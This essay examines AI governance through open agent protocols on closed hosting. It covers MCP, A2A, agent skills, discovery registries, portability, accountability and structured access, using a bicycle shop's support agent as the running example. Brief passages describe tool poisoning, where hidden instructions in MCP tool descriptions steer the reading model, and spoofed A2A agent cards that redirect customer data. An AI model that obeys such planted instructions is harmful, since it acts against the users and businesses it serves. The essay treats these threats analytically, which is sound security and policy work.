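# Open formats on closed infrastructure as a strategy for governing AI

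## What is opened and what is kept closed

Open formats on closed infrastructure is an arrangement in which an AI developer publishes the file formats and protocols its systems use but keeps control of the systems themselves. Anyone may write software that reads the files or follows the protocols, but only the developer, or a company with a contract, runs the model. People who favour the arrangement as a way of governing AI expect that customers can change supplier without starting again and that an identifiable company still answers for what each system does.

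A format, or specification, is a published description of how data or messages must be laid out. A calendar format, for example, requires a file to give an event's start time on a line beginning DTSTART. A protocol is a specification for an exchange, such as passing email between servers, so it also sets who may send what, in which order, and what each reply means. Infrastructure is what runs the system: the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the servers, the accounts, the logs and the software that serves requests. The host is the organisation that runs the infrastructure and can see, refuse or stop what happens on it.

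This split is already common among AI agents, systems that use tools and take actions to carry out tasks rather than only answering. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Twenty supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects AI applications to tools and data, and 23 were fully closed as products, so at least 13 closed products supported the open protocol. The makers of the other seven agents had published the code of their agent framework or harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and runs its actions. Developers therefore differ in which parts they open, but the model is rarely one of them, since almost all 30 agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, whose leading models are closed.

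A developer could open more than its formats by releasing the model's weights. Anyone with the hardware could then download and run the model, and the developer could no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. Users would be completely independent of the developer, but nobody else might be in charge. A developer could also open less, and offer a proprietary interface with its own rules for files and tool connections. One company could then be held responsible, but a customer who left would have to rebuild everything. Using open formats on closed infrastructure is meant to let customers leave, as they can with open weights, while a company still operates the model.

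Agent Plugins 1.0, a format from August 2026 for packaging an agent's written instructions and tool settings in one folder, has an unusually clear boundary between what is open and what is closed. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) lists what stays with the "client", the AI application that loads the folder: installation and updates, permissions, approval steps, sandboxing (walling a program off from the rest of the machine) and checks on who published the package. Three Google employees, Hou, Wang and Blount (2026), defend these omissions in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, arguing that a code editor and a managed company platform have different obligations to their users. That seems right as engineering, but it also means that most of what a regulator would care about is on the closed side.

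### Three senses of "open"

A format can be open in three ways: anyone can read it, anyone has a licence to implement it, or people outside the company that wrote it have a say in how it changes. A company can let anyone read its specification while forbidding competitors to implement it and keeping sole control over changes.

Agent skills, which are folders of written instructions and scripts that teach an agent a kind of task, are open in the first two senses. Anthropic introduced them in October 2025 and published the specification that December. *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (2026), an essay from George Washington University's open-source office (GWU OSPO), notes that the specification has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence and that a few dozen products implement it. Anthropic is still the specification's steward. Outsiders can make proposals in a discussion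 thread, but there is no technical charter or release schedule.

MCP went further when Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a new body under the Linux Foundation whose top tier of members also includes Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Yet moving a protocol to a foundation does not settle who makes decisions about it. Under the Model Context Protocol governance rules, seats belong to individuals and no company has a reserved place, but the two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision by the other maintainers. Only the Lead Maintainers can propose amendments to the rules, and amendments need the support of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and the approval of a Linux Foundation entity. An April update from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced a new Lead Maintainer from Anthropic and a new Core Maintainer from Amazon Web Services.

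None of this is capture, in which one firm gains effective control of a formally open standard. The new Lead Maintainer had co-written the protocol's authorization rules and led a release, which is the usual way to earn such a post. But the list of people with a veto tells a customer more than the foundation's name does about whether next year's version will read this year's files.

### Portability and accountability

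*Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) defines portability as users' ability to read their data and transfer it across platforms, or to let other developers do so for them. That definition is too coarse for agents, because an agent can still do the job badly even when the data transfers intact.

Format portability means that another host can read the user's files or messages. For example, if a shop saves its procedure for returned goods as a skill and then changes agent suppliers, the new supplier's system can open the skill. Functional portability means that what was moved works about as well as before, so the new supplier's agent handles returns correctly as often as the old one did. Practical portability means that the move is permitted and does not take too much time or money. In this case, the shop can finish it over a weekend and owes no exit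 fee.

Two products can comply with the same open specification and still behave differently. GWU OSPO writes in its essay that a skill written for one agent runs in the others, which is fair as a statement about formats. But the developer Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, found the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified". For instance, each client may use a metadata field to store properties that the specification does not define. Nottingham, in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, lists lost functionality among the burdens of switching providers, along with time, expertise and coordination. He concludes that a standard must be complete and precise enough for one provider to replace another, but warns that if it grows too complex, fewer people will implement it, leaving customers with fewer alternatives.

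Accountability has four parts, and an arrangement needs all of them.

- Someone must be identifiable. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from.
- That party must have kept records. A shop that disputes a refund in June needs to see what its agent did in March.
- It must be able to intervene. A host can halt an agent that has started refunding every order, provided that it has built a way to do so.
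- It must answer to a party able to impose consequences. When an airline's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable.

A host with perfect logs that no court, regulator or customer can demand is well informed, but it is not accountable.

### One support agent, part by part

An online bicycle parts shop with six staff, for example, might subscribe to a support agent that answers customers, looks up orders and issues small refunds. The agent's supplier is the host. It runs the harness, the accounts and the logs, and rents the model from a large AI developer.

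Much of such an agent lies outside the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Memory carries facts from one session to the next, skills hold procedures that the model would otherwise improvise each time, and protocols fix the format of the agent's exchanges with tools. The harness connects these and adds limits and monitoring. Eight parts matter for the shop.

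| Part | Usually open or closed | Can it move? | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file (refund policy, tone) | Open; plain text | Yes, by copying | The shop, which wrote it |
| Skills (how to handle a return) | Open format | The files can; equal results are uncertain | Their author, and the shop that installed them |
| Tool connections (orders, payments) | Open protocol, closed services behind it | The settings can; the shop must grant access again | The shop for what it connects; each tool's operator for the tool |
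| Chat history | Closed storage, often with an export | Partly | The host for safekeeping; the shop towards its customers |
| Learned memory ("this customer buys for a school") | Closed | Seldom in full | The host, whose software infers and stores it |
| Model | Closed | No, though a new host may rent the same one | Its developer, for faults in the model |
| Logs | Closed | A copy at best | The host |
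| User accounts | Closed | No; the shop sets up new ones | The host for security; the shop for whom it lets in |

Roughly, the shop can take what it wrote but must leave what the host accumulated. Memory is the clearest case. Moure and colleagues observe that a protocol such as MCP can reach only what a provider chooses to expose, and that in July 2025 OpenAI gave outside developers no access to a user's ChatGPT memories, even with the user's consent. Logs also stay behind, although the shop still needs them after it leaves. If a customer complains in June about something that happened in March, the evidence may be held by a company the shop no longer pays.

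The last column of the table shows who is in a position to answer, which is not always the party a court would hold responsible. Suppose the agent tells a customer that she may return a used wheel after ninety days, when the shop's limit is thirty. The shop is probably responsible to her. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. According to Sookman (2024), the tribunal rejected this argument, holding that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He later added that, according to a Canadian Bar Association article, the chatbot did not use AI. If so, the case confirms old law about programmed computers and is of little use as a guide to language models.

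A German ruling comes closer. In June 2026 the Munich Regional Court held Google directly liable because its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as "the defendant's own statements" (Heaton, *You can't blame the AI*, 2026) and rejected the defence that users could check the sources themselves. Google says it will challenge the judgment (TechCentral, *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*, 2026). However, Google had built and hosted the system as well as showing its output to the public, while the bicycle shop had only shown the output.

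Responsibility is harder to assign among the companies behind the shop. Staufer and colleagues examined HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents much like this one. They describe the finished agent as a joint product, because the platform cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the model's behaviour. Across the whole chain of suppliers they see "accountability diffusion", where no single party bears clear responsibility. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still bring evidence of other people's share of the fault, so the shop, the host and the model's developer can still blame one another. Determining which of them is right will require the host's logs.

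### Leaving a bad host, leaving a strict one

If the shop's host leaks customer data and then doubles its price, the shop can copy its instruction file and skills, enter its tool settings at a competitor, and leave. Supporters of open formats have this case in mind.

In another version, the host holds every refund above £50 until a person approves it, keeps logs for two years, and suspends customers who ignore complaints. The shop finds this slow, so it moves the same files and settings to a competing host that does none of this.

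The format works identically in both versions, so a careless host can read any file that a careful one can. A package such as an Agent Plugin leaves permissions and approval steps to the client, so the refund procedure transfers to the new host without the £50 limit. The shop could write the limit into its instruction file, but that binds the agent only as far as the model follows it, whereas the old host's software stopped the payment whatever the model produced.

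Nottingham wants standards to make switching an explicit goal, because users who cannot leave a service cannot exercise choice. He also grants that a central operator can impose controls many people value, such as content moderation, but that it becomes a choke point when nobody oversees it. Easier switching reduces the operator's power as a choke point, but it also weakens those controls.

How much control is lost by opening the format depends on circumstances outside the format. If the law required every host to have the same approval step, the shop would gain nothing by leaving this one. If the shop's customers preferred a careful seller, it might stay by choice. It might also stay only because it cannot take its agent's memory with it. In that case the £50 rule would survive, but the host could also double its price without losing the shop.

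## What agent protocols specify and what they leave to the host

The bicycle shop lost its £50 approval step when it changed hosts, because the format of its files left approval to whoever ran the agent. The protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another are far more detailed than a folder of instructions, and they do preserve some of the old host's controls. The two main ones are MCP and A2A, the Agent2Agent Protocol, which agents from different makers use to find each other and hand over tasks.

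In both protocols, the capitalised word MUST marks a requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason. A product that ignores a MUST does not follow the specification. Much of MCP's guidance on human approval and record-keeping is marked SHOULD.

### A refund through MCP

An MCP exchange takes place between a client, which is part of the AI application, and a server, which offers tools. (MCP's documents call the whole application a "host", a narrower sense than the organisation that runs it.) Suppose a customer of the shop wants £32 back for a brake set. The shop's agent supplier runs the client, and the shop's payment company runs a server with a refund tool. Under the version of MCP dated 28 July 2026, the exchange goes like this:

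1. The client may ask the server which versions of MCP and which features it supports. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026), every server must be able to answer, but no client has to ask.
2. If the server requires a login and the client has none, the server refuses the request and points to an authorization server, a service that logs people in and issues access tokens. Someone at the shop logs in and approves. The client receives a token that works only for this payment server and has a scope, meaning a list of what it permits.
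3. The client requests the list of tools. Each tool has a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a schema that defines the inputs it takes. The list can depend on the token, so a client with read-only access might never see the refund tool.
4. The model reads the list and picks the refund tool. The client sends the tool's name, the order number and the amount.
5. The server may reply that it first needs something else, such as a confirmation. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached.
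6. The server returns text, structured data or both, and the client passes this to the model. If the payment company's rules forbid the refund, the server marks the result as an error and explains why, and the model can try again with other values.

The login in step 2 follows Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which makes authorization optional. The remaining steps follow Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), which places stricter duties on servers than on clients. The server, here run by the payment company, MUST validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean up its outputs. The client, here run by the supplier whose model triggers the refund, only SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the user what it is about to send, and log tool use for audit. A person SHOULD also always be able to refuse a call.

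The Model Context Protocol project's overview of its specification lists consent among its principles but says that MCP "cannot enforce" them at the protocol level. A payment server receives the same message whether a person approved a refund or the client approved it automatically. Even if approval were a MUST, the server could not detect that a client had skipped it.

The server also receives little reliable information about who is asking. Clients SHOULD send a name and version with each request, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) these are self-reported and the protocol does not verify them, so they should not be used for security decisions. The access token is better evidence because it comes from an account that someone authorised. The July version also favours a registration method in which the client's identifier is a web address, so the payment company can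 check which domain the software belongs to. The domain may identify the supplier, but not the person at the shop who would have to explain the refund. That person's account would be on the authorization server, and the specification treats the workings of that server as out of scope.

### What the stateless design changed

*MCP 2026 Spec Changes* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) compares the same call under the old and new versions of MCP. Under the November 2025 version, the client began with a handshake, in which it agreed a protocol version and a set of features with the server. The server could then issue a session number, which the client had to include in every later request. A request failed if it reached a machine that did not recognise the number. Since July 2026, each request carries its own protocol version and feature list, so any of the server operator's machines can answer it.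 The release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) calls this one of the changes developers asked for most, because they wanted more reliable servers that could handle more traffic.

A server can still keep track of information between calls, but it has to do so through identifiers that the model can see. If the shop's agent starts a basket of spare parts, the server returns an identifier for the basket, and the model includes it in the next call. Because the identifier is ordinary text, a new supplier's agent could in principle finish the basket if the shop gave it the identifier and access to the same account. Knowing the identifier should not be enough by itself, so the specification advises servers that require a login to check the caller's permission every time.

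The effect on records is mixed. A server can no longer assume that calls on the same connection belong to the same conversation, so nothing in the core protocol links the six calls that made up one disputed refund. Little was lost, since session numbers were optional and were never an audit record. MCP now reserves fields for tracing identifiers, which let engineers follow one request across several systems, but it does not require anyone to fill them in. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also schedules the removal of MCP's logging feature, which carries diagnostic messages from server to client. The suggested replacement is OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for tracing.

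Another change could cost the shop money. If a connection breaks before the result arrives, the client must send the request again under a new number. If the payment company has already paid the £32 and only the reply was lost, the repeated request looks like a new refund. The payment company's software has to recognise the duplicate from the order, because the two requests have different numbers.

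For a host that wants to control its agents, however, the new version is an improvement. Each web request now carries the tool's name in its header, where a gateway (a checkpoint that network traffic passes through) can read it without opening the message. A server can also request that clients copy an input into a header, as long as it is text, a whole number or a yes-or-no value. The payment company could request the refund amount in pence, and the shop's supplier could then set its gateway to hold every refund above 5,000 pence. This would restore the £50 rule in a form that no instruction to the model could override. But the rule would be part of the supplier's gateway, so the shop would lose it when it changed supplier.

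### A lost parcel through A2A

MCP lets the shop's agent operate a tool, while A2A lets it hand a whole job to another company's agent. If a pair of wheels never reached a customer, for example, the shop's agent could use A2A to hand the case to the courier's agent that deals with missing parcels.

The courier publishes an agent card, a file describing its agent, at a standard address on its website. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the data in A2A messages, lists the card's required fields, which include a name, a description, a version, the addresses where the agent accepts messages, and its skills. (An A2A skill is only a description of something the agent can do, unrelated to the folders of instructions called agent skills.) The fields for the organisation that provides the agent and for a cryptographic signature are optional. The card can also list the accepted ways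 to log in, from a simple key to certificates on both sides.

The shop's agent logs in and asks the courier's agent to find the parcel and arrange a new delivery. The courier's agent either answers directly or opens a task and returns its number. The shop's agent then follows the task through a fixed set of states. A task starts as submitted, moves to working, and ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. It can also pause if the courier's agent needs more information or authorization. The shop's agent can check the state periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or provide a web address where the courier can send them. The courier's agent returns the result, such as a document with the new delivery date, as an "artifact".

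The shop can request cancellation, but the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* does not guarantee success, since the task may already have finished or may not support cancellation at that stage. If the courier's agent has started sending the wheels to the wrong town, the shop cannot force it to stop, but the courier can.

The authorization pause is the closest A2A comes to a built-in approval step. If a new delivery costs £9, the courier's agent can pause the task and request permission. If the shop's agent was working for another agent, it can pause its own task too, and so on up the chain until the request reaches a person. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) quotes a working draft of the specification under which A2A does not define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it. An agent is not allowed to assume that the permission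 covers later messages in the same task. So if the second delivery also fails, whether the owner's approval covers a third depends on the courier's software or on whoever issued the credential.

AGNTCY develops an identity system meant to fill this gap, so it has a reason to overstate the gap. For example, it claims that neither MCP nor A2A specifies what happens when an agent lacks the authority it needs. That claim is too strong for MCP, where a server that receives a token with too narrow a scope SHOULD name the missing permission, and the client can then ask the user for it. The passages AGNTCY quotes from A2A support its claim about that protocol.

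AGNTCY also points out that an A2A message has no field for the skill it invokes, so the courier's agent has to work out from the text what the shop wants. That text is too vague for software that checks permissions. A gateway can block an MCP refund by the tool's name, but an A2A message may contain only a sentence such as "please sort this out for the customer".

### What the other agent does not show

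A2A's designers assumed that the remote agent would be opaque to the client. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the client does not get the remote agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. It sees the agent's card, the task's number and states, and whatever messages and artifacts the agent returns. If the courier's agent reports that a neighbour at number 14 took the wheels in, the shop cannot tell whether the agent read this in the driver's scan or made it up.

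Opacity helps portability. The courier can replace its model without the shop changing anything, and the shop can send the same message to a rival courier's agent. Neither company has to reveal how its system works, and without that protection many companies would probably not connect their agents.

A2A task records may be incomplete or missing when someone needs them as evidence. Under the specification, the remote agent decides which messages enter a task's history, and clients must not rely on finding important ones there unless the two sides have agreed on it separately. An agent may also delete a finished task. Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that tasks are stored by default in the server's working memory, so the records disappear when the program restarts. He considers this fine for a sample but wrong for anything customers use, and shows how to use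 a database instead. A2A does not require this, so a courier that kept its task records only in memory would still comply.

The courier can still log every step its agent takes, and a court can order it to produce any logs that exist. But the shop cannot find out from the protocol whether the logs exist. The problem grows with each additional company. Ghumare notes that a single request can pass from one agent to another and then through a gateway to several MCP servers, with separate monitoring at each stage. To reconstruct what happened, someone would have to obtain each company's records and match them up.

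Signatures help with the narrower problem of altered cards. An attacker can copy the courier's card and change only the address, so that the shop's agent sends customers' details to a stranger. A client that verifies signatures can detect the change. Ghumare stresses that a valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the card, so the shop must still decide whether to trust the company that signed it.

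### Instruction files

AGENTS.md and SKILL.md have much less to specify because they are files and involve no exchange of messages. AGENTS.md is a plain text file that tells coding agents how to work on a software project, for example which tests to run before submitting a change. It has no required headings or fields. A large project can contain several of them, and the one nearest to the code being edited takes precedence. What the user types overrides them all.

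SKILL.md is the main file in an agent skill's folder. It starts with a short header that must give a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary text. To save space, the agent first loads only the names and descriptions of its skills. It reads a skill's instructions when a task seems to match its description, and opens any scripts or reference documents when it needs them. If a shop describes its returns skill badly, the agent may never read the instructions.

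The header may also list tools that the skill can use without asking for approval, though this field is experimental and support for it varies between products. It is the closest thing the format has to a permission system, but its purpose is to remove approval requests. The header has no field for actions that always need a person's consent, so the shop could not use it to carry its £50 rule to a new host.

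### How an agent finds a service

In the refund and parcel examples, the shop's agent already knew which server or agent to contact. Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is meant for cases where it does not. Bu, Courtney and colleagues (2026) proposed it in *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*, a draft dated 28 May. The four writers work at Google, GoDaddy, Microsoft and Hugging Face.

According to API Evangelist, a company that offers a service puts a catalogue file at a standard address on its own domain. Independent discovery services index these catalogues, much as search engines index web pages. An agent with a task, such as printing labels for a batch of returns, asks a discovery service what is available and receives a ranked set of tools, agents and skills. According to the introduction to the *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*, ARD operates entirely before the call, and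 the agent then uses the chosen service through MCP, A2A or any other method that service supports.

Anyone can publish a catalogue or start a discovery service, but each service ranks its own results. If an agent takes the first result, the company that controls the ranking has a good deal of power over who gets the business. With web search, a person at least looks at the list. When Microsoft announced ARD, its subsidiary GitHub launched an "agent finder" that lets GitHub's coding assistant find and call tools while it is working, so the ranking may take effect before anyone has seen it.

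The discovery services also contain many of the controls. Google co-wrote the open specification and sells a hosted registry, which its *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* recommends to companies that want to trust and govern what their agents use. The registry limits where agents may send data, fixes tools at approved versions and checks cryptographic proof of an agent's authenticity, according to Help Net Security's *Google's open standard for AI agents to discover and verify tools*. A company could replace Google's registry with another that reads the same catalogues, but it would have to set up these policies again.

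### What each specification fixes

In the table, the host is whoever runs the client, server, agent or discovery service in question.

| Matter | MCP | A2A | AGENTS.md and SKILL.md | ARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the responsible person | Fixes an optional login; product names are self-reported. Leaves open who stands behind an account | Fixes optional fields for provider and signature. Leaves open whom to trust | No required field | Ties a catalogue to its publisher's domain. Names no responsible person |
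| Logging | Recommends that clients log tool use. Leaves open what they record and for how long | Fixes the form of a task's history. Leaves open what the agent keeps | Nothing fixed | Outside its scope |
| Permissions | Fixes how a client asks for access; recommends human approval. Leaves open who gets access | Requires an access check on task operations. Leaves the rules open | SKILL.md has an experimental list of pre-approved tools | Outside its scope |
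| Refusal | Fixes error replies. Leaves the grounds open | Fixes a "rejected" state. Leaves the grounds open and requires no explanation | Nothing fixed | Outside its scope |
| Revocation | Servers must refuse expired or invalid tokens. Leaves open when to withdraw one | Fixes how to request cancellation. Leaves open how to withdraw a permission | Nothing fixed; copies keep working | Publishers can edit their own catalogues |
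| Ranking of services | None; the model chooses among the tools it is offered | None; there is no standard registry | None; the model matches descriptions to tasks | Returns ranked results. Leaves the order to each discovery service |

The protocols mostly standardise how systems exchange requests and replies, and rarely what the reply should be. As with Agent Plugins, that suits hosts with different obligations, but it also allows a host to be careless. The shop's supplier could meet all of MCP's requirements for clients while approving every refund automatically and logging none of them. A customer can therefore learn almost nothing about how careful a host is from its support for MCP.

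### How widely companies use them

In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project reported nearly half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits developers use to build its clients and servers. The TypeScript and Python kits had each passed a billion downloads in total. These figures show heavy activity, but they do not count users, because automated systems may download the same kit every time they rebuild a program. The 2025 index of 30 prominent agents, 20 of which supported MCP, is a better guide to how many products a customer could choose from. Neither figure measures how much work passes through the protocol. Austin Parker of the software-monitoring firm Honeycomb, who praises MCP in the same announcement, gives a hint from one company, saying that agents make nearly 20% of interactive queries there each month.

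The published figure for A2A counts supporters rather than users. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), published on 27 August, claims the backing of more than 150 organisations and native support in the clouds of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. But an organisation can back a protocol by lending its name, and a cloud company can offer it without knowing how many customers will use it. The announcement names ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP among the companies that connect their products through A2A and mentions production use in supply chains and financial services, but it gives no total number of users. A shop that hopes to switch between suppliers needs those suppliers to use A2A, and it cannot learn from the list of backers how many do.

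In spring 2026, two companies could both truthfully claim to support A2A and still be unable to exchange a task, because they could be using different versions. Version 1.0, released that March, changed the message format so much that software written for version 0.3 cannot read its messages without a compatibility mode. The official JavaScript kit did not support version 1.0 until 22 July.

The file formats are easier to adopt, because a product only has to read text. When the Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, it said more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks had adopted AGENTS.md. A project can count as an adopter by adding one short file. For skills, the available figure is still GWU OSPO's count of a few dozen products. ARD was still a draft in May 2026, and its list of partner companies is evidence of interest rather than use.

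### The quality of MCP servers

The number of MCP servers is a poor guide to how much real choice customers have. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected 17,630 listings from six online directories over 14 days. Only 8,401 were valid projects, of which 8,060 were servers and the rest clients. More than half of the listings were invalid or of little value. Maintenance was uneven, and many servers depended on the same underlying software, so a customer who switches servers may still be exposed to the same weakness.

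*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used automated checks to examine the code of 1,899 open-source servers and found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them. In 5.5% it found signs of tool poisoning, where a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model that reads it. Two-thirds had "code smells", patterns that tend to make software hard to maintain. Automated checks can raise false alarms and miss real flaws, and open-source servers may differ from those that a payment company runs for its customers. Both studies also predate the July 2026 version.

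The openness that makes MCP convenient also makes tool poisoning possible, because a model can use an unfamiliar tool by reading the description that the tool's author wrote. The specification requires clients to distrust the labels that describe a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server, but it lets the client decide which servers to trust. Compliance tests do not settle that question either. For A2A, Ghumare recommends an inspector that checks an agent's card and messages, and a testing kit that the project runs on its own software. Both can show that the courier's agent sends well-formed messages, but the shop must check separately whether the agent can find a parcel.

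## The case for open formats on closed infrastructure

When a protocol leaves approval and record-keeping to the host, the host can insist on them or skip them. Supporters of open formats on closed infrastructure are relying on hosts to be careful enough to insist. They argue that common formats make it cheaper to leave a bad supplier, and that a company that keeps the model on its own servers can identify its customers, keep records, refuse requests and withdraw access.

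The view is strongest when the two claims are combined. Open formats let a customer leave any particular host, but the customer then has to go to another, because the files are useless without a model to run them. If the bicycle shop's supplier closes its account, the shop can take its refund procedure elsewhere, but only to another company that will know who it is and can also close its account. With open weights, a customer that every host had refused could download a model and run it without a host.

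The argument that switching becomes easier comes mostly from companies that build agent protocols, while the argument for keeping models on a host comes mostly from research on AI governance.

### The saving from a shared protocol

The complaint behind MCP was that "every new data source requires its own custom implementation", as Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) put it. David Soria Parra, one of the protocol's original architects, calls this the n×m problem. If each of *n* applications needs its own connection to each of *m* tools, developers have to build *n* × *m* connections. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool implements the protocol once, which makes *n* + *m* implementations. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* gives the example of five applications and ten internal systems, which need 50 separate connections. The saving grows with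 size:

| Situation | Separate connections | Implementations of a shared protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 5 applications and 10 tools | 50 | 15 |
| 10 applications and 50 tools | 500 | 60 |
| An eleventh application joins the 10 | 50 more | 1 more |
| A fifty-first tool joins the 50 | 10 more | 1 more |

500 is an upper limit, because few applications need every tool. If developers wanted only 12% of the possible pairs, they would need 60 separate connections, and the protocol would save nothing. A protocol implementation may also take longer to build than one narrow connection, since it has to handle logins, errors and new versions. Even if all 500 connections were needed, the protocol would save work only if each implementation took less than about eight times as long as a separate connection.

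Most of this saving goes to developers. The row for the eleventh application matters most to a customer who wants to change supplier. To match the older suppliers, a new agent supplier would have to build only one connection with a protocol, but without a protocol it would have to build 50 or persuade 50 tool makers to build them. The bicycle shop uses only a few tools, so it would save little when it switched, but it might have more suppliers to choose from.

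When OpenAI (2025) helped to found the Agentic AI Foundation, it wrote that open standards make agents "safer, easier to build, and more portable across tools and ...", and that without common conventions agents could end up in incompatible silos. Dane Knecht, Cloudflare's chief technology officer, said in the foundation's launch release that protocols like MCP let anyone build agents "without the fear of vendor lock-in". That claim is somewhat too strong, because a supplier can connect to every tool a shop uses and still keep the shop's chat history when the shop leaves.

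### Structured access

The argument for keeping a model on a host goes back to Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*. At the time, people who worried about the misuse of AI research mostly discussed which information to publish. Shevlane pointed out that a trained model is both information, in the form of a file people can copy, and a tool they can use. A developer who shares the file makes every use of the tool available, good and bad.

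He illustrates this with DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The chatbot worked fully for anyone who found substitute code online and not at all for anyone else, so withholding the code could not separate harmless uses from harmful ones.

Under structured access, the developer lets people use a model in some ways but not others, without giving them a copy. This requires "use controls", which determine who may use the system and for what. The developer can build these into the model, such as by leaving medical text out of the training data, or into its procedures, such as by turning away people who want medical diagnoses. It also needs to stop users from modifying or reproducing the model, since someone who can retrain it can remove the limits built into it.

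Shevlane's main example is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an online interface. OpenAI allowed customers to extract keywords from a text, banned spam, and judged some uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It could enforce these rules because it could see how customers used the model and block those who broke them. It could also change the rules or withdraw a capability that turned out to be harmful. A developer that has published a model cannot take it back, and anyone with a copy can pass it on to people the developer would have refused.

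A developer can keep a little control over a model after people download it. Shevlane describes licence keys that expire, encrypted weights that work only with a secret key, and models designed to fail if anyone alters them. But he considers these methods less secure than a hosted service, and the developer still cannot directly monitor what happens on someone else's computer. An ordinary open-weight release does not include these protections.

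More importantly, a company that downloads open weights and sells access to the model becomes a host itself. It can require logins, keep logs and close accounts just as OpenAI can, but it cannot stop a customer it has refused from downloading the same weights. The real advantage of closed weights is that refused customers don't have that option.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports warnings, some of them from developers of closed models, that users can remove the safeguards from open weights and that nobody can repair a vulnerability in every copy. A host that finds a flaw can fix it for all its customers at once. However, the paper also notes that open-weight models have grown in number faster than closed ones since 2023, and that the performance gap has shrunk. As the gap shrinks, a host's refusal matters less, because the customer can do nearly as well with a downloaded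 model.

Shevlane also answers the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI developers, who have a commercial interest in selling their services. He replies that governments could set rules for who gets access to what, just as they forbid retailers to sell alcohol to minors, or that independent bodies could set the standards. He also doubts that publishing a model distributes power, because each user gains the freedom to use the model but no say in how anyone else uses it. If democratising AI means that people decide together how to use it, publication makes this harder. The weak would not necessarily benefit most from publication either, since an employee, for example, cannot start using a surveillance system on their boss.

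This is a good reply to people who think open weights would solve the problem of power, but it relies on rules that structured access does not provide. Shevlane mainly wants to control users, whereas accountability also requires someone to control the host.

### Boudreau's handheld computers

The arrangement also depends on a company being able to give outsiders access without giving up control. In *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation*, the economist Kevin Boudreau (2010) studied 21 handheld computing systems between 1990 and 2004 and distinguished between granting access to a platform and giving up control of it. Palm granted access when it licensed its operating system to other device makers, such as Handspring and Sony. Psion gave up control when it put its operating system into Symbian, a company it owned jointly with Nokia and other phone makers.

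Boudreau measured how quickly companies developed new devices for each system. Granting more access to independent hardware companies increased this rate by up to five times, depending on how much access the owner gave and how. Giving up some control of the operating system as well raised the rate further, but only by about a tenth as much, so most of the benefit came from letting others build on the platform. In a later chapter on the same industry, *Platform Boundary Choices & Governance* (2017), he found that most successful platform owners opened up to outside developers while still coordinating the whole system.

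MCP grants a similar kind of access, since a tool maker can connect a product to Claude or ChatGPT without controlling the model. If agents resemble handheld computers, AI developers can expect most of the outside innovation they want while keeping their models closed.

The comparison calls for caution because platform owners chose how open to be, and an owner that expected many new devices may have opened up for that reason. Statistical methods can reduce this problem, but with only 21 systems they probably can't remove it. The fivefold increase was also the largest, so the typical increase was smaller.

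Boudreau counted new devices but did not measure how easily customers could leave. The many new Palm devices gave buyers more choice while tying them more closely to Palm's operating system. Device makers also received copies of the operating system and sold them inside their products, so Palm could not monitor each customer or cut one off. Boudreau's results support the idea that a company can keep control over the design of an open platform, which Android later tested on a far larger scale, but they are not evidence about whether a host can control each use.

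### Why companies give protocols away

In the Agentic AI Foundation's launch release, Anthropic's Mike Krieger said that MCP began as an internal project "to solve a problem our own teams were facing". Anthropic published it with the stated aim of helping the most advanced models give better and more relevant answers. That aim is already commercial, because Anthropic sells access to a model that is worth more to customers if it can read their calendars and databases. With an open protocol, other companies do much of the work of building those connections. By December 2025, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, while Claude's own directory listed over 75 connectors that used the protocol.

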